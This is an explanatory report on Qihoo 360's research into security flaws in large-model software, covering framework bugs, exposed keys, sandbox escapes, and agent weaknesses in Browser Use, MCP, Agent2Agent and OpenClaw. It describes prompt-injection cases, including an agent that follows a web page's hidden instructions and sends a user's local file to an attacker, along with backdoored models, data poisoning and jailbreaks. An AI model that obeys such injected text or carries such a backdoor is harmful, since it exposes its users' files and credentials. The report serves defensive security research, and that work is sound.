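# Qihoo 360's research on security flaws in large-model systems

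## What is Qihoo 360, and what has it published on the security of large models?

Qihoo 360 is a Chinese internet security company based in Beijing. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded it in 2005. It began with antivirus software such as 360 Safeguard and later added a web browser, a phone app store and a search engine. Zhou, who had earlier sold a search company to Yahoo, is its chairman and chief executive. He controls 51.38% of the votes, according to the company's shareholder notice *关于控股股东解散清算相关事项暨股东权益变动的提示性公告* (2024). The company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange as 三六零 ("three six zero"). In May 2020 the United States added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on national security grounds.

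The company also develops its own large model, 360 Zhinao. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a large AI model, mostly a language model of the kind behind chatbots. 三六零's *2024 年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的半年度评估报告* (2024), a progress report to investors, describes 360 as a technology company with both AI and digital security capabilities, and reports research spending of 1.515 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, or 41.05% of revenue. 环球网's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025), an article on the news site Huanqiu, reports that 360 justifies combining the two by arguing that ordinary security firms do not understand AI deeply enough and that model makers have too little practice in attack and defence. 360 also has a commercial interest in large-model security, since it sells protection against the dangers it publicises.

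### The software around a model

A large model is a file of numbers that can't do anything without other software. Developers use programs called frameworks to train models, run them and build applications on them. Examples are llama.cpp, which runs language models efficiently; Ray, which spreads computation over many machines; and Dify, a kit for building AI applications with little programming. An agent is a system in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a command line or the user's files. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. Many developers have built "Claw" products on its code or modelled them on its design.

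Some attacks manipulate the model. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output it should have been trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Other attacks exploit flaws in the surrounding programs and would work just as well on software unrelated to AI. One of the most serious of these flaws is remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Developers whose applications must run model-written code often confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from affecting the rest of the machine.

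### The publications and the units behind them

Several units of 360 publish on these matters, and their names are easy to confuse. The main publications are these:

- **November 2017.** Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, disclosed flaws in the software beneath three deep learning frameworks. Two of the four authors worked at the Qihoo 360 Security Research Lab.
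- **Second half of 2024.** 360's *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on Security Vulnerabilities of Large Models") presents nearly 40 flaws in large-model software. The document names no issuing unit.
- **February 2025.** Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey by Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the 360 AI Security Lab, analysed 529 known flaws in 75 large-model projects.
- **2025.** 360漏洞研究院's *智能体安全实践报告* ("Agent Security Practice Report") covers 21 flaws in agent software. 360漏洞研究院 is the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, which worked with the computer science department of Tsinghua University.
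- **8 November 2025.** Hu Zhenquan, president of the 360 Digital Security Group, released a white paper on large-model security at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where Hu also set out the company's protective products, as 环球网 reported.
- **19 May 2026.** 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) lists 23 flaws in OpenClaw and ten related products.
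- **June 2026.** The 360 AI Security Research Institute issued a study of how AI finds software flaws. The text in 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026) is publicity material from the company.
- **17 September 2026.** The 360 AI Security Lab issued a report on how to test large models for safety before and after release, which the Cover News reporter Lei Qiang summarised (雷 (2026), in *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明”*).

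The PDF of the 2024 report is undated, but it was most likely published in the last months of 2024. It mentions a demonstration at Black Hat USA 2024, a security conference held in August, so it cannot be older than that. The flaws in its table that are numbered in the international catalogue all have numbers beginning with 2024, and *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, an online listing, dates the llama.cpp entries among them to July and August. The agent report is also undated, but all 19 catalogue numbers in its table begin with 2025, which suggests it was published that year.

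### From the 2017 paper to the three layers

The 2017 paper is only partly 360's work. Qixue Xiao, its first author, and Deyue Zhang gave the 360 lab as their affiliation, while Kang Li was at the University of Georgia and Weilin Xu at the University of Virginia. They examined TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, then popular deep-learning frameworks, and began by measuring how much code an application built on them relied on. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines and used 97 Python modules. Caffe had only about 127,000 lines but linked to more than 130 outside libraries. The team found dozens of flaws, fifteen of which received numbers in the public catalogue. According to their table, all fifteen came from borrowed packages, eleven of them from OpenCV, a library that reads and processes images.

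One of the OpenCV flaws shows how such an attack works. A BMP picture can include a palette, which is a table of the colours it uses. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes of memory for the palette but copied in as many colours as the file declared, so a file that declared too many made it write past the reserved space into neighbouring memory. Xiao and colleagues built such a picture, fed it to a sample image classifier that came with Caffe, and obtained a remote command line on the machine. The attack did not involve the neural network, because the fault is in the code that reads the picture file.

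Xiao's team divided an application into three layers: the model and the application logic on top, the framework in the middle, and third-party packages at the bottom. 360's 2024 report also uses three layers, but it puts the model and the application in separate layers and has no layer for third-party packages.

The model layer concerns what a model has learned and how it responds to input. 360's simplest example is a backdoor in a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Someone has trained the model on examples that pair the word "Hey" with the label "negative", so it labels "Hey, I'm so happy!" as negative. Such a backdoor is hard to find because the model works normally on every sentence without the trigger, and the usual methods of program analysis reveal little about a neural network.

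The framework layer covers the tools that train and run the model, and a common risk here is opening a model file from the internet. PyTorch, a widely used framework, can load models in the Pickle format. A Pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out as it opens the file, so an attacker can include their own command. 360 considers loading an untrusted model equivalent to running an untrusted program.

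At the application layer, which covers the finished product, 360 found a flaw in AnythingLLM, a chatbot that answers questions from a user's own documents. The application may hold keys to paid services such as OpenAI's models or Bing search. One of its web addresses returned its settings, including any keys, to anyone who sent a single request, without requiring a login. A stranger could then use those services through the owner's keys.

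These cases explain why software can be insecure even when its model is well aligned, meaning trained to refuse harmful requests and keep to its user's wishes. Alignment affects what the model writes, but an attacker can obtain the AnythingLLM keys without prompting the model, and the command in a Pickle file runs while the model is still loading. Wang and colleagues complain that research has concentrated on jailbreaks, backdoors and similar attacks on content and has overlooked the underlying software.

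The separation is not complete, though. PandasAI, another application in the 2024 report, uses a model to turn plain-language questions into database commands, then runs them without checking them, so a malicious question can become a malicious command. A safer model might not produce some of these commands, but the flaw 360 describes is the missing check, which remains whichever model the developer uses.

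### How a flaw gets from discovery to patch

To find flaws, Xiao's team relied largely on fuzzing, which involves feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes. For the 2024 report, 360 used its own security model to analyse the code of open-source projects, which helped its researchers audit them quickly. That model descends from Zhinao, according to 环球网's promotional article *报告:360安全大模型行业第一,稳站唯一AI实战应用企业*. By the time of the OpenClaw report, 360 was using a vulnerability-mining agent, its own AI system for finding software flaws, for much of the work.

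Zhou presented this system in June 2026 under the name Tulongfeng (图龙锋). According to 360's description in CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a group of agents works out where a program is most exposed and follows data from file to file to find a weak point. The agents then set up a sandbox, write attack code and run it there to confirm the flaw. Much of 360's published work concerns open-source software, which anyone may download and examine. Red teaming, a related practice, means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

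The finder then normally tells the developer privately, so that a fix can come out before attackers learn of the flaw. The developer tries to reproduce the flaw and confirms or disputes it. At some point the flaw may also receive an identifier, most famously a CVE number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The number consists of a year and a serial number and identifies an entry in the international public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. China has two national databases, CNNVD and CNVD, and 360 also reports its findings to them. Finally, the developer releases a patch, which users have to install.

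Many of the flaws that researchers find have not been confirmed or fixed. Company figures in 财经网 show that 360's agent found 13 flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and that the project had confirmed 12 and fixed five by late June 2026. The same text gives the agent's total as 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, about 3%. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 56.7% of the 529 flaws in their wider sample, or roughly 300, and judged 8% of those fixes ineffective. 360 also reported two flaws to the national database, one in Windows and one in Microsoft Office, that had gone unnoticed for about five and eight years. Both now have fixes, and Microsoft's security team credited 360 for the Office flaw, according to 环球网's *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露*.

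An identifier therefore shows that someone has registered a flaw, but not whether a patch exists. The 2024 report's table gives a CVE number in 23 of its 35 rows, and the agent report gives one for 19 of 21. The OpenClaw report gives a CNNVD number for all 23 flaws but no CVE numbers, so a reader who wants to check them has to start from a Chinese database.

A patch from the original developer may also fail to reach everyone who needs it. Some Claw products include a copy of OpenClaw, and their makers have to repackage and test each new version before customers get the fix. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute found that the latest version of one such product, aimed at businesses, still contained an OpenClaw flaw that let an outsider get past a login check, even though a patch already existed.

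### 360's own finds and the risks it describes

360 did not discover that flaw, which already had a tracking number (ZDI-CAN-29311) from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers. 360 found that the product's maker had not applied the fix. All three main reports mix 360's own discoveries with problems that others had already made public. The table of flaws near the front of each report is the best guide to which are which.

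In the 2024 report, that table lists flaws in software but none in models. The chapter on the model layer describes known attacks. Its best-known picture comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and shows a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a tiny change to the image. The danger of Pickle files was also common knowledge. The framework chapter covers flaws that 360 found in llama.cpp, but it gives a section of similar length to Ray, which is not in the table. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster over the network can run code on it. Ray's developers regard that as the purpose of the product and leave it to users to keep the cluster on an isolated network. Other researchers had already reported attacks on exposed clusters.

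In the agent report, 360漏洞研究院 warns that some of its cases are risk factors in a design and may not be complete, usable vulnerabilities. The cases involving Google's Agent Development Kit and the agents OpenManus and OpenHands belong in that group, since none of the three is in the table. PySpur and Steel Browser, which the report also discusses, are in the table, with CVE numbers.

The findings in the OpenClaw report are harder to sort. Its most striking figure is the more than 535 security advisories that OpenClaw's own project page had published by 11 May 2026. The table credits 360 with four flaws in OpenClaw itself. To prevent misuse, 360 replaced the names of the other products in its case studies with "Certain Claw1", "Claw4" and so on, so readers often cannot tell which case belongs to which row of the table.

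## What flaws did 360 find in the software that runs large models?

360 says its researchers found nearly 40 flaws in a 2024 audit with help from its security model, but the table in the 2024 report has only 35 rows. 360 doesn't say how many false alarms there were or compare the audit with one done without the model, so outsiders can't judge how much the model contributed.

Fifteen of the 35 rows are labelled "remote code execution". Five of these, in LangFlow, Horovod, vLLM, Ragflow and Vanna, have no CVE number. The other 20 rows include crashes, escapes from isolated environments, and path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads a program to files outside its intended folder.

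360's table swaps two of the CVE numbers. It gives CVE-2024-10190 to BentoML, a tool for putting models into service, and CVE-2024-9070 to Horovod, a tool for training models on many machines. The catalogue lists them the other way round, as GitLab's *CVE-2024-10190* (2025) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9070* (2025) show. Both flaws allow remote code execution, so the swap doesn't change the totals.

### Messages between machines

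A large model often needs more memory or computing power than one machine has, so frameworks divide the work among several. 360 examined how popular frameworks do this and concluded that almost none had a good security design.

Its most serious example is in llama.cpp. According to Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects that run models on a user's own hardware. Its optional rpc-server component lets one computer send part of a model's calculations to another. The messages between them describe tensors, the blocks of numbers a model calculates with, and each description includes the memory address of the tensor's data.

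The server used that address without checking it. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could send it data with any memory address, and the server would copy the data there. Memory also holds information that determines which instructions a program runs next, so an attacker who overwrites the right spot can make the program run their code. Another flaw could help an attacker find that spot, because a request to read a tensor also accepted any address and returned whatever was there. 360 combined these two flaws with others, including a buffer overflow, to run code on the machine. An attacker could then take control of the whole cluster.

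Public databases rate the flaws separately. *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the writing flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) gives the reading flaw 5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) gives the same score to the overflow, which may leak data from memory. 360 labels all three as remote code execution, which is accurate for the combination but overstates what the reading flaw does alone. The llama.cpp developers fixed all three in version b3561, in August 2024.

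That fix left another flaw, which GitHub's *GHSA-j8rj-fmpv-wcxw*, an advisory from 2026, traces to the original rpc-server code of May 2024. The function that unpacks a tensor skipped its checks if one field of the message was zero, which let an attacker read and write memory with a single request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) again gives a severity of 9.8 and lists version b8492 as the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* covers a further flaw in the same function that b8492 did not fix. The GitHub report of this flaw closed automatically because of inactivity.

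Meanwhile, the maintainers had begun to treat the component as unsafe by design. In April 2025, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025) added a warning against using it on an untrusted network. Llama.cpp's *Security Policy* does not count problems that arise from ignoring such warnings as vulnerabilities, and it notes that volunteers maintain the project. In January 2026, the project accepted *security* (ngxson, 2026), a change that further narrowed its definition of a vulnerability. The maintainers still patched the flaw of April 2026.

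Such flaws may persist partly because of a lack of testing. The security blog Root Cause noted that llama.cpp's fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz, a public collection of automated tests, did not cover the RPC code, although the blog's author thought fuzzing it locally would be trivial. The problems also extend beyond rpc-server. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports ten more llama.cpp vulnerabilities, two of which affect its ordinary web server, llama-server, and have a severity score of 9.2.

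Horovod's developers had tried harder to protect the traffic between machines. Horovod sends Python objects in a packed form, and unpacking a malicious object can run code. Each message therefore carries a signature made with a secret key. The receiving service checks the signature before unpacking the message, and discards the message if the signature is wrong. Horovod also shuts down some services as soon as they finish their task.

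360 found a way past both precautions. Horovod kept the signing key in another service, which would send it to anyone who found the right network port. Trying the possible ports took about ten seconds, far less time than training usually takes. 360 also found a service that accepted signed messages and stayed open throughout training. An attacker could fetch the key, sign a malicious object and send it to that service, which would accept the signature and unpack the object.

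GitLab describes a different Horovod flaw, in which the attacker sends a malicious object directly to the service that coordinates the machines, without logging in. The signing-key attack is therefore probably the Horovod row without a CVE number. In May 2026 GitLab still listed every version up to 0.28.1 as vulnerable to the malicious-object attack, with no fix available. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Horovod package* also includes a 2026 entry for a flaw in Horovod's key-value server that lets strangers store data the training machines later unpack.

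### Ray and the isolated network

In a Ray cluster, one machine, the head node, accepts tasks and distributes them to the others. The service that receives the tasks does not check who sent them, so one simple request is enough to run code across the entire cluster.

Ray's developers say that running the programs it receives is its purpose and that isolation is the user's job. This defence has some force, since a tool for distributing programs has to run them, but it does not settle who should be allowed to send them.

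360 replies that users often can't guarantee the isolation Ray depends on. It cites attacks in which someone with access to Ray opened a malicious web page, and a script on the page made the browser send a request to the local Ray service. A firewall against outside traffic doesn't stop such a request, because the victim's browser is already inside the trusted network. A login requirement normally would, because the malicious page would lack the credentials.

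Wang and colleagues found that the developers of many other frameworks also assume a secure local environment, while a significant number of users run them on open networks. Their example is ShadowRay, an attack campaign that the security company Oligo documented in 2024. 360 compares these frameworks unfavourably with Spark, a data-processing platform, and Kubernetes, which manages clusters. Both provide some authentication and security controls, and model frameworks often run on top of them.

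### Model files that contain programs

Isolating the network does not stop an attack that the user brings in with a downloaded model. In a Pickle file, the REDUCE instruction makes this possible by calling a Python function while the computer rebuilds the stored objects. An attacker can choose any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system.

Other formats have similar problems. In the Keras library, a model can include a "Lambda layer" containing custom code, which Keras unpacks when it loads certain files. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations, which may include reading and writing files. Wang and colleagues describe a danger from the chat template in lollms-webui, a chat application. A chat template is text that sets out how to arrange a conversation for the model, and the application used a tool that could run code to process a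 template from a remote source.

A malicious model can do more damage on a shared service than on one person's computer. 360 cites an incident that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, disclosed in April 2024. A Pickle file allowed code to run on the platform's cloud systems, and weak permissions in Amazon's Kubernetes service then made it possible to reach other customers' areas.

The developers of the main frameworks mostly respond by warning in their security guides against loading models of unknown origin, or by recommending that users load them in a sandbox, as llama.cpp does. Such flaws are hard to detect automatically. Detection tools usually trace untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. On a website the entry points are well known, such as a form that a visitor fills in. But Wang and colleagues explain that model files can come from many remote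 locations, which makes it hard to specify in advance what the tool should treat as untrusted.

### Speed and memory checks

Some weaknesses in frameworks remain after someone has reported them. The frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and Paddle let developers write in Python but do the heavy calculation in C++, a fast language that leaves much of the memory checking to the programmer. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in China and elsewhere found that unusual values passed to certain functions could corrupt memory. 360 examined these frameworks again for the 2024 report and found some of the reported flaws still there, along with others that nobody had made public. It could still crash the latest versions of TensorFlow and Paddle with short pieces of code.

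360 suggests that developers may be putting speed first. Training calls some functions repeatedly, so each additional check slows it down, and a slow framework loses its main selling point. The 2024 report does not measure how much time the checks would add, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

The other reason 360 gives is that these flaws are hard to exploit. An attacker would have to make the program call a particular function and control the values passed to it. Normally only the framework's own user can do both, and someone with that much control probably has an easier way to run code. 360 therefore accepts that leaving such flaws open can be a reasonable compromise. This reasoning does not apply to rpc-server, where the dangerous values arrived over the network.

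Wang and colleagues' data suggest that Paddle is especially prone to memory flaws. It accounts for 41 of the 47 flaws they collected in C++ projects. In one, a function accepted negative numbers where only positive ones made sense and wrote outside its allotted memory.

### Applications that expose keys or run commands

Attacks on finished applications can be much simpler than attacks on memory. AnythingLLM exposed its stored keys through a web address, "setup-complete", that was meant to report whether initial set-up was complete. The developers had put a login check on other sensitive addresses but not on this one.

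INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6842* (2025) lists version 1.5.5 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.5. Protect AI's *Sensitive Information Exposure via /setup-complete API* (2024), public since 23 July 2024, reports that the developers patched the flaw in a later release. The catalogue entry did not appear until March 2025, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-6842* (2025). In the meantime, users had trouble telling whether their version was safe. Tenable's *AnythingLLM API Sensitive Information Disclosure* (2024), which describes an automated check for the flaw, notes that AnythingLLM did not seem to manage its release versions properly. Tenable advised users to install the latest version or consider other software. Updating does not secure keys that an attacker has already copied, so the owner also has to replace them.

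Intel Neural Compressor, a tool for making models smaller and faster, had a much older kind of flaw, called SQL injection. Its Neural Solution component accepts jobs from users and records them in a database. It pasted the user's text directly into a command in SQL, the language of many databases, so a user could include SQL in that text and the database would run it. 360 also found that users could inject operating system commands.

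The table gives no CVE number for 360's find, so it is unclear which of Intel's fixes corresponds to it. In an advisory of 12 November, Intel (2024) announced updates for flaws that included SQL injection in versions before 3.0. Snyk's earlier entry, *SQL Injection Affecting neural-compressor package* (2024), describes SQL injection and remote code execution in Neural Solution, says version 2.5 fixes them, and lists the finder as unknown.

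In PandasAI the model writes the SQL, so an attacker has to ask a question that leads the model to write a harmful command. 360 found that such commands could read and write important system files, which could lead to remote code execution. Checking the question for suspicious SQL would not be enough, since the question may contain none.

Wang and colleagues attribute 28 of the flaws in their sample to software that trusted a model's output. Such output can become a database query, a program or part of a web page, and each needs its own safeguards. They think developers may rely too heavily on input filters and the model's alignment.

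### The escape from Dify's sandbox

Malicious code is hard to recognise from its text, so applications that run users' code depend heavily on the sandbox. Dify users can supply code in a workflow (a chain of steps) or in the templates that prepare text for a model. Dify sends this code to DifySandbox, which uses Seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system.

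360 states that it escaped from this sandbox and ran code outside it as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. It does not explain how, but MITRE's official catalogue record, *Code Injection in langgenius/dify* (2025), outlines the method. An attacker with an ordinary account gets Dify to send a request to its own sandbox service, which outsiders normally can't reach but which accepts requests from inside the system. The attacker can use this request to run Python code as root and could delete the entire sandbox service. The record gives a severity of 8.8 and links to the developers' fix.

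According to MITRE, the code runs as root within the sandbox environment, while 360 says that it runs outside. They could both be right if by "sandbox" 360 means the restricted process in which user code normally runs, and MITRE means the larger environment that contains the whole sandbox service. The ability to delete that service fits this reading. If so, the attacker had escaped the restrictions on their own code but had not necessarily gained control of the computer running Dify.

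OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3466* (2025) describes a later flaw in Dify's sandbox that let users replace basic JavaScript functions before the sandbox's restrictions took effect, and then run code as root. The flaw put secret keys and internal servers at risk until Dify's developers fixed it in version 1.1.3. 360 describes the sandbox behind ChatGPT's code execution as more mature than Dify's. OpenAI built it on gVisor, a Google system that isolates programs from the underlying operating system.

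### How 360's finds compare with a larger sample

360 chose which projects to audit, so its table can't show which kinds of flaw are most common. The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues is broader. They gathered 4,157 reports from public databases, a bug bounty platform and security companies. They removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and older reports, which left 597, then read these by hand and kept 529. The flaws date from January 2023 to October 2024. Two researchers classified them independently, and a third settled disagreements.

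About half of the flaws (50.3%) were in applications and the tools that connect them to models. Another 42.7% were in what Wang's team calls the model layer. This layer includes software for training, running and monitoring models, so it overlaps with 360's framework layer. Only 7% involved storing or preparing data. AnythingLLM had the most entries of any project, 49, while llama.cpp had five.

The most common cause, at 45.7%, was poor control over resources such as files, memory and network connections. Failure to neutralise dangerous input or output caused 25.1% of the flaws, and weak access control caused 12.3%. Path traversal alone accounted for 130 flaws, about a quarter of the sample, but for only three rows of 360's table. The difference is partly due to labelling, since 360 often names what an attacker can achieve, such as remote code execution, while Wang's team classified the underlying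 mistake.

These shares also depend on where people looked. Of the 597 reports that the team read by hand, 397 came from huntr, a platform that pays people who report flaws in AI software. The survey is not fully independent of 360's own results, because some of its authors are 360 researchers and several of 360's finds, including those in Dify and AnythingLLM, also have reports on huntr.

In the survey's sample, 24 ineffective fixes led to 34 further flaws. More than half of these cases involved path traversal or injection. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, ran Python code that a model had written, so an attacker could get it to run harmful code by prompting the model to write it. The developers blocked code that contained certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, but attackers could get around the block by asking for code without underscores.

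## What did 360 find about jailbreaks, data leaks, prompt injection and agents?

360's 2024 report has a chapter on attacks against the model itself, covering poisoned training data, backdoors, jailbreaks and data leaks. Most of the chapter summarises other people's research, often without naming the researchers. 360's own findings in this area come from its later work on agents, where misleading text can cause a model to hand over files or run programs.

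### Attacks on the model

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful examples in a model's training data. Developers often train on public datasets or web pages, which they don't always clean well. 360 cites research showing that $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of captioned images. It also cites a finding that as few as 100 poisoned examples can make a large model produce malicious output in various tasks. Attackers who can't reach the original data may still be able to poison a model later, because many developers retrain their models on data from daily use. 360 suggests that people who repeat a falsehood to a chatbot often enough could affect its answers to others, but reports no test of this.

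An attacker can install a backdoor such as the "Hey" trigger by poisoning, by replacing a model file in cloud storage, or by sharing a tampered model online. 360 describes a case on Hugging Chat Assistants, a service for building chatbots from models that other people have customised. When a user typed an email address, one such model included in its reply an image link that contained the address and pointed to the attacker's server. The user's device then sent the address to that server when it tried to load the image. According to 360, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing Chat now block such images by default. This prevents leaks through image links, but a backdoored model could leak data in other ways.

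360 traces jailbreaks back to attacks on image classifiers. The altered panda picture came from the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The formula is x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the picture, J the error and ε the small size of the shift. A language model reads whole words or word fragments, which can't be shifted slightly, so attackers change the wording instead.

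The report's example of a jailbreak combines an appeal to a survival instinct, planted memories and a structured data format, which together made a model keep producing unethical content. 360 gives no success rate, so the example doesn't show how vulnerable any particular model was. The report also points out that a jailbreak is often only one step in a longer attack, and does more damage when other software acts on the output.

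The part on data leaks is equally general. A model may reveal personal data it memorised in training, or its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer wrote. An attacker who compares many questions and answers may also be able to reconstruct training examples or learn enough about the model to copy it. 360 reports no experiment of its own here, and the leaks it did find, such as AnythingLLM's keys, were in ordinary software.

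### Local services that a web page can reach

Eleven of the 21 flaws in the agent report let an attacker read or write files that should be off limits. The two without a CVE number are in Flowise and n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. None of the 21 is labeled "prompt injection".

Agent frameworks often start a small service on the developer's computer for testing and managing agents. If the service listens on 127.0.0.1, it accepts connections only from that computer, so developers tend to leave out a login. A malicious web page can still reach it through the developer's browser, as in the attacks on Ray. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another service's reply without permission, but the page can still send the request, which is sometimes enough for an attack.

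PySpur, a kit for assembling agents from visual blocks, met all the conditions for such an attack. Its service had no login, and some of its blocks made unsafe use of Jinja2, a template tool that can evaluate expressions inside text. A malicious page could plant and run code by sending a few requests in a row, without seeing any replies. A developer who opened that page while PySpur was running could lose control of the computer.

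Google's Agent Development Kit listened on 0.0.0.0, so other devices on the local network could also connect to it. The address was hardcoded, although the documentation suggested that connections came only from the same machine. The kit also accepted WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections. Browsers do not by default stop a page from opening a WebSocket to another service or reading the replies, so a malicious page could exchange messages with the agent and use its tools without the user noticing.

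This browser route has since been found in OpenClaw. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a browser connection to guess the password of an OpenClaw service open only to the local machine. Google planned a general defence in Chrome, Private Network Access, but postponed it in late 2024 because of compatibility problems. 360 recommends that frameworks listen on 127.0.0.1 by default and also require a login.

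### Instructions in tool descriptions and web pages

An agent's software gives its model a description of what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises this. Whoever writes a description can include instructions that the model follows and the user never sees. 360 and Tsinghua add that mcp.so, a directory of such tools, did little to review uploads, so an attacker could imitate the name and description of a tool that people already use. A tool that runs on the user's computer can also execute malicious code, like any other downloaded program. The operator of a remote tool can send harmful replies after the user has come to trust it.

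Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents pass tasks to one another, has similar weaknesses. Each agent has a card listing its name, description and skills. Google's sample code puts the description into the prompt of the agent that assigns tasks. Some programs show users the general description but not the skill details, where an attacker could hide malicious instructions. One agent's output may also be the next agent's input, so a malicious reply can spread. 360 presents these as possible routes of attack and gives no case of an attack on a named product.

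Its test of Browser Use is more concrete. Browser Use lets a model operate a web browser to carry out a user's task, and it works in a loop:

1. The software opens a page and runs a script that lists the parts a user could interact with, such as buttons and text fields.
2. It inserts the descriptions of these elements into a message to the model, along with the browser's state and the history so far.
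3. The model chooses an action, and the software performs it in the browser.
4. The software stores the result in the agent's memory and repeats the process until the task is finished or can't continue.

The weakness is in the second step. The software did not filter the descriptions, so text from a stranger's page reached the model in the same kind of message as a user's request, and the model could not reliably tell the two apart.

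In 360's test, an agent followed instructions on a web page instead of doing its original task. It opened a sensitive file on the user's device, which a browser can do through an address beginning with "file://". It then copied the contents into its memory, went to an attacker-controlled page and submitted them in a form. The attacker would not need to own the first page, since the instructions could be in a comment, an email or a manipulated search result.

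360 does not report how often the attack worked or which models it tried, so the test shows only that the attack is possible. The theft also depended on the software letting the model read local files and send data to any website. If either permission had been missing, the same instructions could still have misled the agent, but it could not have sent out the file in this way.

### Settings that weakened the sandbox

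Permissions also undermined the sandboxes of two agents that 360 examined. Both used Docker, which runs programs in separate containers on one operating system. Docker is convenient and uses fairly few computing resources. But its containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an attacker with enough privileges in a container may be able to break out.

OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, started its container with safe default settings, but then opened a command line inside it in privileged mode and ran its commands there. Privileged mode removes most of the limits on the kernel operations a program can request, so using it undid much of the container's protection.

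OpenHands, a software development agent, used one container for its server and another for the code it was working on. The server had to manage the development container, so the developers gave it access to Docker's control socket, which let it control every container and affect the host. The development container had full network access and could call the server's interfaces. 360 concluded that malicious code could move from the development container to the server and then to the host. It inferred this path from the design and does not describe carrying out the whole attack.

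### The OpenClaw study

In its OpenClaw study a year later, 360 Vulnerability Research Institute rated two of the 23 flaws critical, ten high and 11 medium. Both critical flaws allowed remote command execution in CoPaw. Only one of the 23, a medium-severity flaw in Nanobot, is labelled "prompt injection", while eight involve bypassing a login or permission check. Many of the flaws 360 found in agents were therefore conventional software flaws, although an agent's wide access to files and commands makes the consequences worse.

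360 sorts OpenClaw's problems by four boundaries that should back each other up. The authentication boundary determines who may use the agent's services. The network boundary limits which systems the agent can contact and which can contact it. The execution boundary restricts the commands it runs, and the control boundary is meant to keep outsiders from changing its task.

The authentication boundary is hard to maintain because OpenClaw has several entrances, including a command line, a web page and programming interfaces, and each needs its own check. 360 gives the example of a flaw involving a setting called gatewayUrl. This appears to be the flaw that, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the security company DepthFirst discovered in January 2026. OpenClaw's web page trusted an address in a link and sent the user's login token there.

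At the network boundary, the recurring problem is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. At the execution boundary, OpenClaw switches between Docker containers, direct execution on the host and rules that exist only in software, which can leave gaps. The control boundary is the hardest to defend because web pages, tool results and add-ons called skills all feed into the model's prompt. In the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, attackers distributed malicious skills on a large scale.

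360 says its mining agent found a flaw in OpenClaw's approval step. OpenClaw checked that the user had approved a script but not that the script was unchanged, so an attacker could replace the code after approval. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) describes a closely matching flaw, which OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2026.3.11. The entry doesn't name who found the flaw, so it can't confirm 360's claim.

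### Inherited and repeated flaws

Five products that 360 surveyed added features around an OpenClaw core. Such products can inherit old flaws from OpenClaw, as one business product did when it shipped without an existing patch. Its copy of OpenClaw stored the internet address of a user who had logged in from a private network, then admitted every later request from that address, which an attacker could also forge.

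The added features also introduced security flaws. One product let its agent control a browser through a local connection that required no login. A malicious web page could use that connection to send the browser to an internal address and steal the user's access token. In another product, an email attachment with a crafted file name could overwrite system programs.

Other developers wrote their products from scratch and still repeated some of OpenClaw's mistakes. One product blocked requests to the local machine but did not recognise the machine's address when it was written as an older IPv4 address inside a newer IPv6 one. OpenClaw had made similar errors. 360 attributes such repeats to a shared design, but GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Flowise package* includes the same gap in Flowise, which is not a Claw product. The repeat may therefore come less from OpenClaw's design than from a common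 programming mistake.

Some flaws were in the defences themselves. An assistant written in Rust, which 360 calls Claw6, generated a six-digit pairing code when it started and gave an access token to anyone who sent the correct code. There are only a million such codes, so the server locked out clients that guessed too often. But it identified clients solely by the X-Forwarded-For header, a line in the request that normally records the sender's original address but that the sender can set to anything. An attacker could change this line before reaching the limit, appear to be a new client, and keep guessing until a code worked.

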